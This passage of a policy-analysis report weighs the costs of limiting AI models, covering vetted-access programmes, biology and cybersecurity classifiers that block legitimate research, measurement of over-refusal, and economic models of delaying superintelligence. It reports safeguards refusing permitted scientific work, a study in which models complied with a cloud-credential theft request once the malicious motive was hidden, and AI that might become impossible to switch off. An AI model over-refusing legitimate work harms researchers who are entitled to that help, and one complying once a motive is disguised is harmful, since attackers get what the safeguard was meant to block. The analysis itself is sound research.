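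People outside the programme kept the ordinary GPT-5.4, so they lost only what the special version would have added. OpenAI gave no figures for that difference, how many applicants it turns down, or how long applicants wait. It reported that its scanning tool, Codex Security, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious flaws. This shows that OpenAI's models can help defenders, but not what the vetting achieved, because Codex Security is a separate product.

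The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Biology after the safeguards improved

When Fable 5 came out, its classifiers redirected almost all biology questions to a weaker model. The overall redirection rate of 5% of sessions doesn't show this. If biology made up 2% of sessions and the classifiers redirected all of them, biology would add only two percentage points to the overall rate, but a biologist would get the weaker model in every biology session.

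On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the change cut biology redirects by about 85% in the company's tests. Unless the new classifier misses dangerous requests, the eliminated redirects involved questions that Anthropic now thinks the model can safely answer. The clearest gains were for people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork.

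Professional research, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, remained blocked. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a request for help with that would look alarming. So although redirects fell by 85%, the loss to drug research may hardly have changed.

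Anthropic defends the broad block by arguing that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. This is persuasive if we count sessions, because interrupting 5% of sessions for 59 days affects about as many as withdrawing the model from everyone for three days. But much of the disruption fell on biologists, and for researchers it continued after the 59 days.

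The cost to a redirected biologist also depends on which model answers instead. By August that was Opus 5. Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, give a rough idea of the difference:

| Public Fable model | Score | Opus model | Score | Share of Fable's score lost by using Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 24.7% | Opus 5 | 29.0% | None |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | Opus 5 | 29.0% | 45% |
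| Fable 5.2 | 74.6% | Opus 5.5 | 58.7% | 21% |

Redirecting people from Fable 5 to Opus 5 may not have set them back at all on work of this kind. Once Fable 5.1 arrived, nearly the same rule set them back substantially. The last row assumes that researchers would use Opus 5.5 instead of Fable 5.2. None of these percentages measures a biologist's actual loss, because the test covers science in general and the Fable models were tested with safeguards on.

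Anthropic's scientists found that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their target, compared with a typical 10–15%. Outside laboratories might see similar gains, but these results come from the company that sells the models, and faster design does not shorten the trials. Nobody has measured how much research outside laboratories could not do because of the restriction, or how much later any patient will get a treatment.

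### What refusal figures measure

The most useful published evidence on the blocked share comes from pairs of models that differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, the public model, Fable 5.1, scored 55.8% and the restricted model, Mythos 5.1, scored 60.9%, so the public model completed about 8% fewer tasks. On the science test, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, a loss of about 1%. Anthropic put the standard error for an earlier set of results on that test at 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so this 0.7-point gap could easily be due to chance.

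These comparisons are better evidence than a count of redirects because they hold the underlying model constant. But their results depend on the choice of tasks. The safeguards might interfere far more than 8% of the time for someone who tests hospital networks, while a web designer might never notice them.

Other published figures give a percentage change without the starting rate. Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from Fable 5.1's security safeguards than from the earlier ones on Fable 5. That could mean a fall from ten interruptions per hundred sessions to four, or from one to 0.4. The 85% fall in biology redirects also lacks a starting rate.

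Complaints are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users had called the safeguards overly broad. These complaints suggest that the safeguards blocked some legitimate use, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much, because satisfied users rarely write in and people who gave up on the model may not either.

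Anthropic has published much more about how well its safeguards stop misuse than about how much legitimate work they block. Before the launch of Fable 5, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a general method of defeating the safeguards. An outside partner sent the model harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known tricks, and it complied with none. To test legitimate use in a comparable way, researchers would run a large set of real tasks from security teams and laboratories with the safeguards on and off, and have specialists judge the results. Until somebody publishes such a test, officials will have good evidence about how often those attacks succeed but little about what share of legitimate work is blocked.

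Refusals can also depend on how a user describes a request. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, gave three leading models two requests, each to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, copy the files and erase the logs. The models refused when the introduction was openly malicious and complied when it was not. One pair of requests does not show how often this happens, but it does show that a filter can let through an attacker who hides a motive. The researchers argue that such filters also block honest defenders.

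They propose judging the technical content of a request instead. Experts would rate how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much skill the task takes, how much it helps defence, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Scanning private code for common flaws would contribute little to an attack. Writing an exploit for each flaw would contribute more, and finding targets and running the exploits against them would carry out most of it. Fable 5.1's rules similarly distinguish finding flaws from exploiting them. The researchers accept that an attacker can still split a job into harmless-looking pieces.

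### Removing the skill from the model

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still completed most of them. One likely reason is that hacking skill comes largely from general ability, as it did with Mythos Preview, and Moonshot did not want to remove that ability.

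Defensive skill may well have fallen too, since defenders also need to understand how attacks work. Moonshot cannot tell from a single hacking score, so it would need to compare the two versions on defensive tasks, such as writing patches and recognising a break-in from a network's records. If defensive scores fell by much less than the hacking score, the method would reduce misuse with little loss of defensive skill, but if they fell equally, it would have weakened defenders as well as attackers.

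Vetting users cannot undo this kind of restriction, because a hospital's security team downloads the same weakened model as everyone else. A defender with enough skill and computing power could train an open-weight model on the missing material, but so could a criminal group.

### Withholding a discovery

In the newest case, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the two companies had separately used AI to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot calculate how long other defenders have waited.

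At least one other company knew something before the statement. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, saying on 2 December that "we were briefed on something". The same day, the National Security Agency called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. Eight large technology companies also urged organisations to switch as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

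Secrecy harms defenders less here than with an ordinary software flaw, because the replacement already exists and they can install it without knowing what is wrong with the old system. But without the details, they can't decide what to fix first. Prince advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, two widely used methods, could be at risk. If the weaknesses affect only one of them, some organisations will hurry to replace systems that could have waited. Nobody has published an estimate of the resulting loss.

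The companies are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This could hinder the researchers who make cryptography trustworthy. According to the statement, systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, yet it mentions no exemption for academics who make such attempts. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who thinks slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, the main benefit of the secrecy is that it gives people time to switch.

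### Who can pass an identity check

A filter based only on the request treats attackers and defenders the same when they ask for the same thing. An identity check gives the company another way to tell them apart. Suppose a filter stops 80% of misuse but also blocks all legitimate work of a certain kind. The company then lets vetted users bypass the filter, and the vetting admits 60% of legitimate users along with 5% of the misuse that the filter had stopped. The share of legitimate work blocked falls from 100% to 40%, while the share of misuse that gets through rises from 20% to 24%.

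If the legitimate work is worth $10bn a year, the checks restore $6bn of it. They are worthwhile unless misuse would do more than $150bn of harm a year without them. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why vetting suits security work better than virology, where a single mistake could cause that much harm.

Anthropic could have kept serving American customers during the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 if it had been able to confirm nationality quickly.

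Checks also keep out some people with good reasons to want access:

- OpenAI warns that access to its more permissive models may be limited for customers who do not let it retain their data, and for those who reach the models through another company's platform.
- Since 1 September, individual members of its security programme have needed stronger account protection, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, a post by a company that sells security keys.
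- For biology, OpenAI limits its special access programme to select institutions that have service agreements with it.
- Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations.

A volunteer who maintains free software at home may fail several of these tests without being dangerous. OpenAI says it wants objective criteria and automatic checks to avoid deciding arbitrarily who may defend themselves. These measures should help people who have the right documents, but do less for those without an employer or institution to vouch for them.

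Differential access means rules that deliberately give defenders more capability than others. Its supporters would have developers promote low-risk tools widely, vet users of riskier ones, and give the most dangerous to very few. But a small hospital may badly need protection and still be too poorly secured to be trusted with a powerful hacking model. A security company could instead use the model on the hospital's behalf. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a version of this in which Mythos is built into defensive tools that such organisations already use. The hospital would get some of the benefit without passing the checks itself, but this would not help an independent researcher who wants to experiment with the model.

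Vetting could also produce the missing measurements. The second group of Mythos partners joined eight weeks after the first, so Anthropic could compare how many serious flaws each group fixed in that time. But the groups differ in other ways, and the first 50 partners may have had better security teams. When a programme has more qualified applicants than places, the company could run a fairer test by admitting some of them by lottery and the rest three months later, then counting what each group patched or discovered in between.

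## How the discount rate changes the best length of delay

Most of the access limits of 2026 lasted weeks or months, and over such short periods the discount rate hardly matters. At 3% a year, a benefit that arrives 26 weeks late loses about 1.5% of its value. A benefit 74 years away, the lag in Clancy's model, loses nearly 90%. The rate matters a great deal for a delay to superintelligence, because much of the hoped-for benefit is extra years of life centuries from now.

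### Three reasons to discount

People give less weight to later benefits for three different reasons:

- They may be impatient (pure time preference). At 3% a year, a healthy year that someone is certain to enjoy in 20 years' time counts for about 55% of a healthy year today.
- They may die first. Someone with a 2.5% chance of dying each year has about a 60% chance of living another 20 years.
- They may doubt the forecast. Clancy's 2% a year gives a benefit 20 years away about 67% of its full weight.

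Someone who applies all three gives that benefit about 22% of its full weight.

These rates all enter the arithmetic in the same way, but a policy can change some and not others. A cure for ageing, for example, would make people less likely to die early without making them more patient. Bostrom therefore uses the discount rate for pure time preference alone and models death rates separately. An analyst who modelled deaths separately but used a standard economic rate that already allowed for them would count them twice.

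The chance of dying before a cure arrives also matters more to a person than to a society. A patient who dies too soon gets nothing from the cure, but other people still benefit. Bostrom counts her loss in full because he takes a person-affecting view, on which the only effects that matter are those on people who exist now or will exist regardless of the decision.

Some long-term effects are easier to predict than others. One reader of Bostrom's paper argued that governments neglect the distant future mostly because they can't predict it, and that extinction is an exception. Nobody can predict what a country's economy will look like in 200 years, except that there won't be one if everyone in the country is dead. This argument seems mostly right, although it is still uncertain how good the lost future would have been.

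### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone has a healthy 20-year-old's death rate and can expect another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy when:

*(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40*

The break-even risk is therefore about 97%. If success would extend the average remaining life only to 60 years, the break-even risk is 33%.

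These figures give a year of life in the 30th century the same weight as next year. Adding pure time preference to the same comparison lowers the break-even risk considerably:

| Discount rate | 1,400 years, same quality of life | 1,400 years, twice as good | 60 years, same quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 99% | 33% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% | 21% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% | 15% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% | 11% |

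At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years of life today, and the 40 years that people risk losing are worth about 18. The 97% figure therefore assumes that people don't discount future years.

Some readers thought the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate a point. It matters much less with a discount rate. At a 3% rate, replacing 1,400 years with a billion years raises the break-even risk only from 44% to 45%.

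### How long to wait

In practice people could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that this research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes. The best time to wait is:

*t\* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]*

- *t\** is the best delay in years. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.
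- *p₀* is the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. If the risk falls by 20% a year, *r* is −ln(0.8), or 0.223.
- *m₀* is the yearly death rate before launch, 1 ÷ 40, or 0.025.
- *m₁* is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.0007.
- *ρ* is the rate of pure time preference.

The formula comes from comparing the gains and losses from waiting slightly longer. Some people die before the launch and miss its benefits, but the launch becomes safer, and people who would have died in a failed launch live a little longer. At first, the gains outweigh the losses. The gains shrink as the risk falls, and the best time to launch is when they no longer outweigh the losses.

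Suppose the initial risk is 20% and falls by 20% a year. Without discounting, people should launch once the risk reaches 9.8%, which takes 3.2 years. At a discount rate of 3%, they should wait until it reaches 8.7%, which takes 3.7 years.

The effect reverses if life after a successful launch is also better. When later life is *k* times as good as life now, the formulas in Bostrom's appendices imply that people should launch once the risk falls to:

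*p\* = [m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ) ÷ k] ÷ (m₀ + ρ + r)*

With the same 20% risk and 20% yearly progress, the best delays in years are:

| Discount rate | Later life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.5% | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 3% | 3.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the first column, the only benefit of launching is a longer life, and most of the extra years are so distant that discounting removes much of their value. The years that people could lose in a failed launch are closer, so discounting reduces their value less. An impatient person therefore prefers a longer delay. In the other columns, life also improves as soon as the launch succeeds. Waiting postpones that improvement, which gives an impatient person a reason to launch sooner.

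A higher discount rate shortens the best delay whenever *k* is greater than 1 + (*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ *r*. In this example, later life needs to be only about 11% better. If safety research reduced the risk by 1% a year, later life would have to be about 3.4 times as good.

The pace of safety research usually matters more than the discount rate. These are the best delays in years with no discounting and no change in the quality of life:

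| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress often makes waiting pointless. The longest delays come from a high initial risk combined with progress that is slow but still worth having. (Bostrom's published table gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4 for the 95% case, an error that a reader found by rebuilding the model.)

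The same reader wondered whether people following the model would ever launch, since next year's calculation might again give a wait of three years. They would, because the risk is lower each time they repeat the calculation, so the remaining wait gets shorter. Bostrom sees a danger of endless delay if people discount the next few moments much more steeply than later ones. A swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water acts as if her discount rate were about 50% a minute. People who found every launch date too frightening when it arrived could postpone superintelligence in the same way.

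### A pause once the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady pace. Until someone builds a superintelligent system, researchers can study only weaker ones. After that, they can test the system itself and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

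An example with invented rates shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the risk falls at 90% a year for the first six months, 50% a year for the next twelve months, and 10% a year after that. Suppose also that later life is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%.

| Risk when the system first exists | Best pause, fast early progress | Risk at launch | Best pause, steady 10% a year | Risk at launch |
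|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 months | 1.7% | None | 5% |
| 20% | 9 months | 5.3% | None | 20% |
| 50% | 18 months | 7.9% | 6.7 years | 25% |

If the risk starts at 50%, fast early progress allows a much shorter pause and a much safer launch. Bostrom's scenarios follow a similar pattern, and the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

This leads to Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety research goes much faster once the system exists, people may do better to build it sooner and pause then. The advice depends on someone being able to pause at that stage. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use up its lead to do so, but he estimates that current leads are a few months. A nine-month pause might outlast that lead, and an 18-month pause would almost certainly need rivals or governments to agree.

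Bostrom also considers safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. He supposes that the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. One test at the outset would move that average to about 20% after a pass or 80% after a failure. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. However, these tests distinguish poorly between a 10% risk and a 20% one, and they help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

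### If fewer people die during the wait

People lose less by waiting if ordinary medicine improves. The earlier example assumed 20% risk, 20% yearly progress and later life twice as good. If other treatments had already cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best delay would rise from 1.5 to 5.4 years at a 3% discount rate, from 2.2 to 8.1 years at 1.5%, and from 3.1 to about 22 years with no discounting. In that case, someone who expected superintelligence to lengthen life but not improve it would have no reason to launch it.

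Discounting limits how much lower mortality lengthens the best pause, because impatient people still want the better life soon even if they are unlikely to die while they wait. In Bostrom's scenarios with fast early progress, lower mortality makes the best pause somewhat longer at a 3% discount rate. At 1.5%, it can make the pause much longer if the initial risk is very high.

The anti-aging treatments wouldn't have to exist yet. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with about the same risk of death as they now face in less than ten years.

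AI systems just short of superintelligence could instead make wars or engineered pandemics more likely, in which case more people would die during a delay. Doubling the present death rate would reduce the best delay in the example from 1.5 years to zero. Bostrom considers a sudden rise in mortality more likely than a sudden fall around that time.

One reader objected that Bostrom tests the effect of better medicine without estimating how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because Bostrom says that effective treatments for ageing could push the best date back considerably. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later), would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. He noted that longevity research has been slow so far, but gave no probability.

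### Whether the 97% is a recommendation

The now-or-never comparison drew the most criticism. One reader pointed out that it treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. The gamble is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

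Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation shows only that launching would raise average life expectancy, and it does not account for who gains and who loses. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people in a lottery and allowing a technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same.

The reply answers the narrow charge, but in his later models the best launch date can still carry a large risk. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best date without discounting comes after nearly nine years, when the risk is 32%.

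He allows for some caution in one version of the model, where each extra year of life is worth less to people who already expect many. If that worth declines at a middle rate taken from health economics, the delay in the earlier example rises from 1.5 years to about 2.7.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom has left himself a defence against the charge of recklessness, because he can say that his conclusions are only what follows from one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom should still take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations to a later paper that may come too late. He also worries that policymakers will take the analysis literally.

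Häggström notes that in some cases the best choice under the model is to launch immediately at a 95% risk. In the basic timing model, this happens only if waiting would bring no safety progress. Even a 0.1% yearly fall in the risk would justify waiting about 17 years. With no progress and a 3% discount rate, the best choice under the same model would be never to launch.

When forum readers made a similar complaint, Bostrom said he would not necessarily endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight among other views, so it is useful to know what it implies. He accepted that people might misuse the paper, which warns that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

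Häggström's other main objection is about consent. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, but he told a reader with a related concern that a patient decides whether to have surgery and can still use an analysis of the risks. That is reasonable, but the analogy is limited because a failed launch would also kill everyone who had refused, whereas a surgeon operates on one patient who has agreed.

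### Whether waiting brings safety

Bostrom's formula assumes that risk falls as time passes, but in reality researchers have to reduce it, and they may fail or never get the resources to try. The 3.2-year wait in the first example would raise life expectancy by about 49 years if safety research went as planned. If the research achieved nothing, the wait would lower life expectancy by about 83 years, because many people would die waiting for a launch that was no safer. If those were the only two possibilities, the research would need about a 63% chance of success to justify the full wait.

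*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. Each new advance adds danger, and so does every month of using existing models, so a pause stops only the danger from new advances.

Gan bases his example on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the company reaches AI that outperforms top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A regulator wants to cap the monthly danger without delaying any advance by more than a year. Meeting the cap requires halving the final model's danger about 5.8 times. Even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety, this would take at least 17.2 months of the 30 available. If safety research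 were less than 57% as productive as the example assumes, no plan could meet both of the regulator's goals.

In Gan's solution, the company spends the first months entirely on safety and then follows its original development path. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use much of the rest for safety. With the assumed productivity, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers begins with 7.5 months of safety work, and customers lose about 4.1% of the value of five years of service.

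Companies can also do more safety research without any delay. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the company moves computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, and keeps every development date the same. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Crediting a delay with all the safety research done during it would therefore overstate what the delay achieved. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so these results mainly show how much depends on that number.

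Bostrom gives other reasons why a pause might not bring safety. It might come too early or push development into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends. One critic replied that most of these reasons describe a failed pause and aren't arguments against a successful one. That is true, but officials deciding whether to pause can't assume it will succeed.

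### Future generations

A launch that kills everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom's models give this no weight, and small changes to that assumption greatly change the best length of delay. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk of extinction at launch would be about 6% after 11 years, compared with about 19% after eight months.

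Life expectancy changes slowly around the best date, so a small loss of it allows a much longer delay. In the same example, waiting five years instead of eight months would reduce people's life expectancy by only about 2.4%. Bostrom's best dates are therefore much less exact than they look, and someone who cares even slightly about future people has a good reason to choose a later one.

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already approached the question from the other side, by asking what gives humanity the best chance of survival. The main cost of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, wipes out humanity first. In Binder's model, the highest acceptable risk is:

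*background rate of extinction ÷ (background rate of extinction + r)*

If the background rate is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, humanity should launch only when that risk is down to about 1%. A risk that starts at 20% takes about 29 years to fall that far. Bostrom's best delay for the same starting risk and pace of progress is eight months, mostly because he uses the yearly death rate of individuals, 2.5%, which is 25 times the background rate.

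Binder also notes that a government worried about its own survival would accept more risk than is best for humanity. Sharing a new safety technique could then backfire by reducing the risk enough for that government to launch, but not enough to make the launch good for everyone else.

On a forum, Bostrom defended his approach by arguing that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic has the stronger point, because even modest concern for later generations adds years to the best delay.

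### Why a higher rate can favour either side

A higher discount rate shrinks whatever comes later, so its effect depends on the order in which gains and losses arrive. That order differs between the models:

| Model | What the delay applies to | A higher rate favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy, deaths only | A year of all science | The pause | The danger begins in 15 years, but the benefits take 74 |
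| Clancy, with extinction | A year of all science | Continuing science, if the rate applies to the long-run future | The future that extinction would destroy counts for less |
| Commey, when a hostile state already has the capability | One AI model | Withholding the model | The irreversible loss comes on the day of release, but the benefits arrive over many years |
| Bostrom, later life only longer | Superintelligence | A longer wait | The extra years are far away |
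| Bostrom, later life much better | Superintelligence | An earlier launch | Waiting postpones an improvement that would start immediately |

The two results from Clancy's model are opposite because the first rate is the yearly chance that past trends will end, while the second applies to the future after they end. If both rates were raised at once, we would have to redo the calculation to tell which option gains.

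## When catastrophe outweighs forgone gains

A 1% chance of losing $100bn has the same expected value as a certain loss of $1bn, but few people would treat the two alike. A very large loss can count for more than its expected value because money matters more to people who have little left. Some losses are also impossible to recover from, and extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Economists who have modelled these effects mostly study AI that could transform the whole economy, so their estimates do not apply to withholding a single model.

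### Why a loss can outweigh an equal gain

Economists use curvature, γ, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. The first case is called logarithmic utility, and Clancy used it in his model of science. This table gives the harm of losing part of one's consumption, divided by the benefit of gaining the same amount:

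| Share of consumption lost or gained | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 19 | 137 |

A loss of 0.1% of world income is roughly $100bn a year. If everyone shared it in proportion to their income, an analyst could count it dollar for dollar whatever the value of γ. Curvature matters only when people lose a large part of what they have. Even then, an analyst can't use curvature alone to value the loss from extinction, because extinction takes away life as well as income.

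### How much danger growth can justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, compares faster growth with the risk of extinction. Suppose a society can run a powerful AI for *T* years. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate *g* and carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at the start, and the survivors' consumption then stays constant:

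*expected wellbeing = e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀ × e^(gT)*

Here *c₀* is consumption today and *u(c)* is the wellbeing from a year of life at consumption *c*. Death counts as zero. Running the AI a little longer brings extra consumption worth *g × c × u′(c)*, where *u′(c)* is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also puts the whole of *u(c)* at risk with probability *δ*. The society should stop when the two are equal:

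*u(c) ÷ [c × u′(c)] = g ÷ δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 a year. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10, so people should run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. If the risk is 2%, the right side is 5, which is already below 6, so they should never start. The break-even risk is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year.

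With a 1% yearly risk, γ determines how soon people reach the stopping point:

| γ | Rise in consumption | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 1, consumption must grow 2.7-fold to raise the value of a year of life by one year's consumption, so people can become very rich before they have too much to lose. When γ is 2, the value of life rises almost in line with consumption. Jones made up the 1% and 2% risks for illustration. He cautions in Stanford GSB Insights' *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* (2024) that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive.

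### Why medicine changes the answer

Jones's second model poses a single choice. Society can adopt AI for good, at the price of a one-off risk of extinction, or never adopt it. The highest acceptable risk is:

*1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future if AI succeeds)*

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c* units, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. A year of life is therefore worth 6 units now and can never be worth more than 7, however much consumption grows.

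| Future if AI succeeds | Value when γ = 2 | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 2 | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 2% growth, death rate halved | 438 | 26% | 25% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 458 | 29% | 26.5% |

The future without AI is worth 325 units when γ is 2. Jones does not report the third row, which is calculated from his formula. Halving the death rate with no added growth justifies several times as much danger as infinite wealth does. Wealth improves years that are already close to their maximum value, whereas medicine adds more years at full value. Extinction would also take away years of life, so people can trade years for years without curvature shrinking the gain. Bostrom's thresholds in the last section were high for a similar reason.

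When γ is close to 1, wealth has no such ceiling. The highest acceptable risk is then about 35% for 10% growth and 93% for infinite consumption.

The medical result depends on how much medicine would improve without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate in 30 years, the 29% threshold falls to about 15%. Anyone who uses Jones's figures to justify a dangerous launch therefore needs to show that AI would bring the cures decades sooner.

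Jones also shows that giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI does nothing for health, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure results largely from holding the birth rate constant, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In another of Jones's examples, a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan, which gives a limit of 50%.

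Like Bostrom's 97% figure, these thresholds rest on the assumption that a given chance of everyone dying is as bad as the certain death of the same share of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of everyone dying much worse, and adopting that view would lower the thresholds.

### Why another model tolerates far less risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask a similar question about AI that can do all economically valuable work. Their planner chooses between 1.75% growth without such AI and 30% growth with it, and discounts the future at 3% a year. If the only danger is immediate extinction, the planner accepts a risk of about 45% when γ is 1, but only 0.28% when γ is 1.5 and about 0.001% when γ is 2.

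The difference from Jones's results comes partly from curvature and partly from the value placed on life. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their published figures fit current consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. When γ is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using Jones's value of life, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence that ordinary caution rules out transformative AI.

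A more useful part of the paper considers AI that becomes dangerous after launch. A system might start with goals that suit people but fail to correct them as the world changes, or its rapid growth might gradually damage the environment. In either case, a safe launch would not show that the danger had passed, and people might no longer be able to switch the system off.

Growiec and Prettner also give an evolutionary reason for fearing extinction more than ordinary death. A family or species can recover from individual deaths by having children, but not if all its members die at once.

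### What a pause could add

Jones's society cannot make the AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024) adds that option in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post that extends Jones's first model. He also lets consumption grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, which weakens the case for using it even without the safety option. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15 when γ is close to 1. When γ is 2 or 3, the best choice becomes never to run it.

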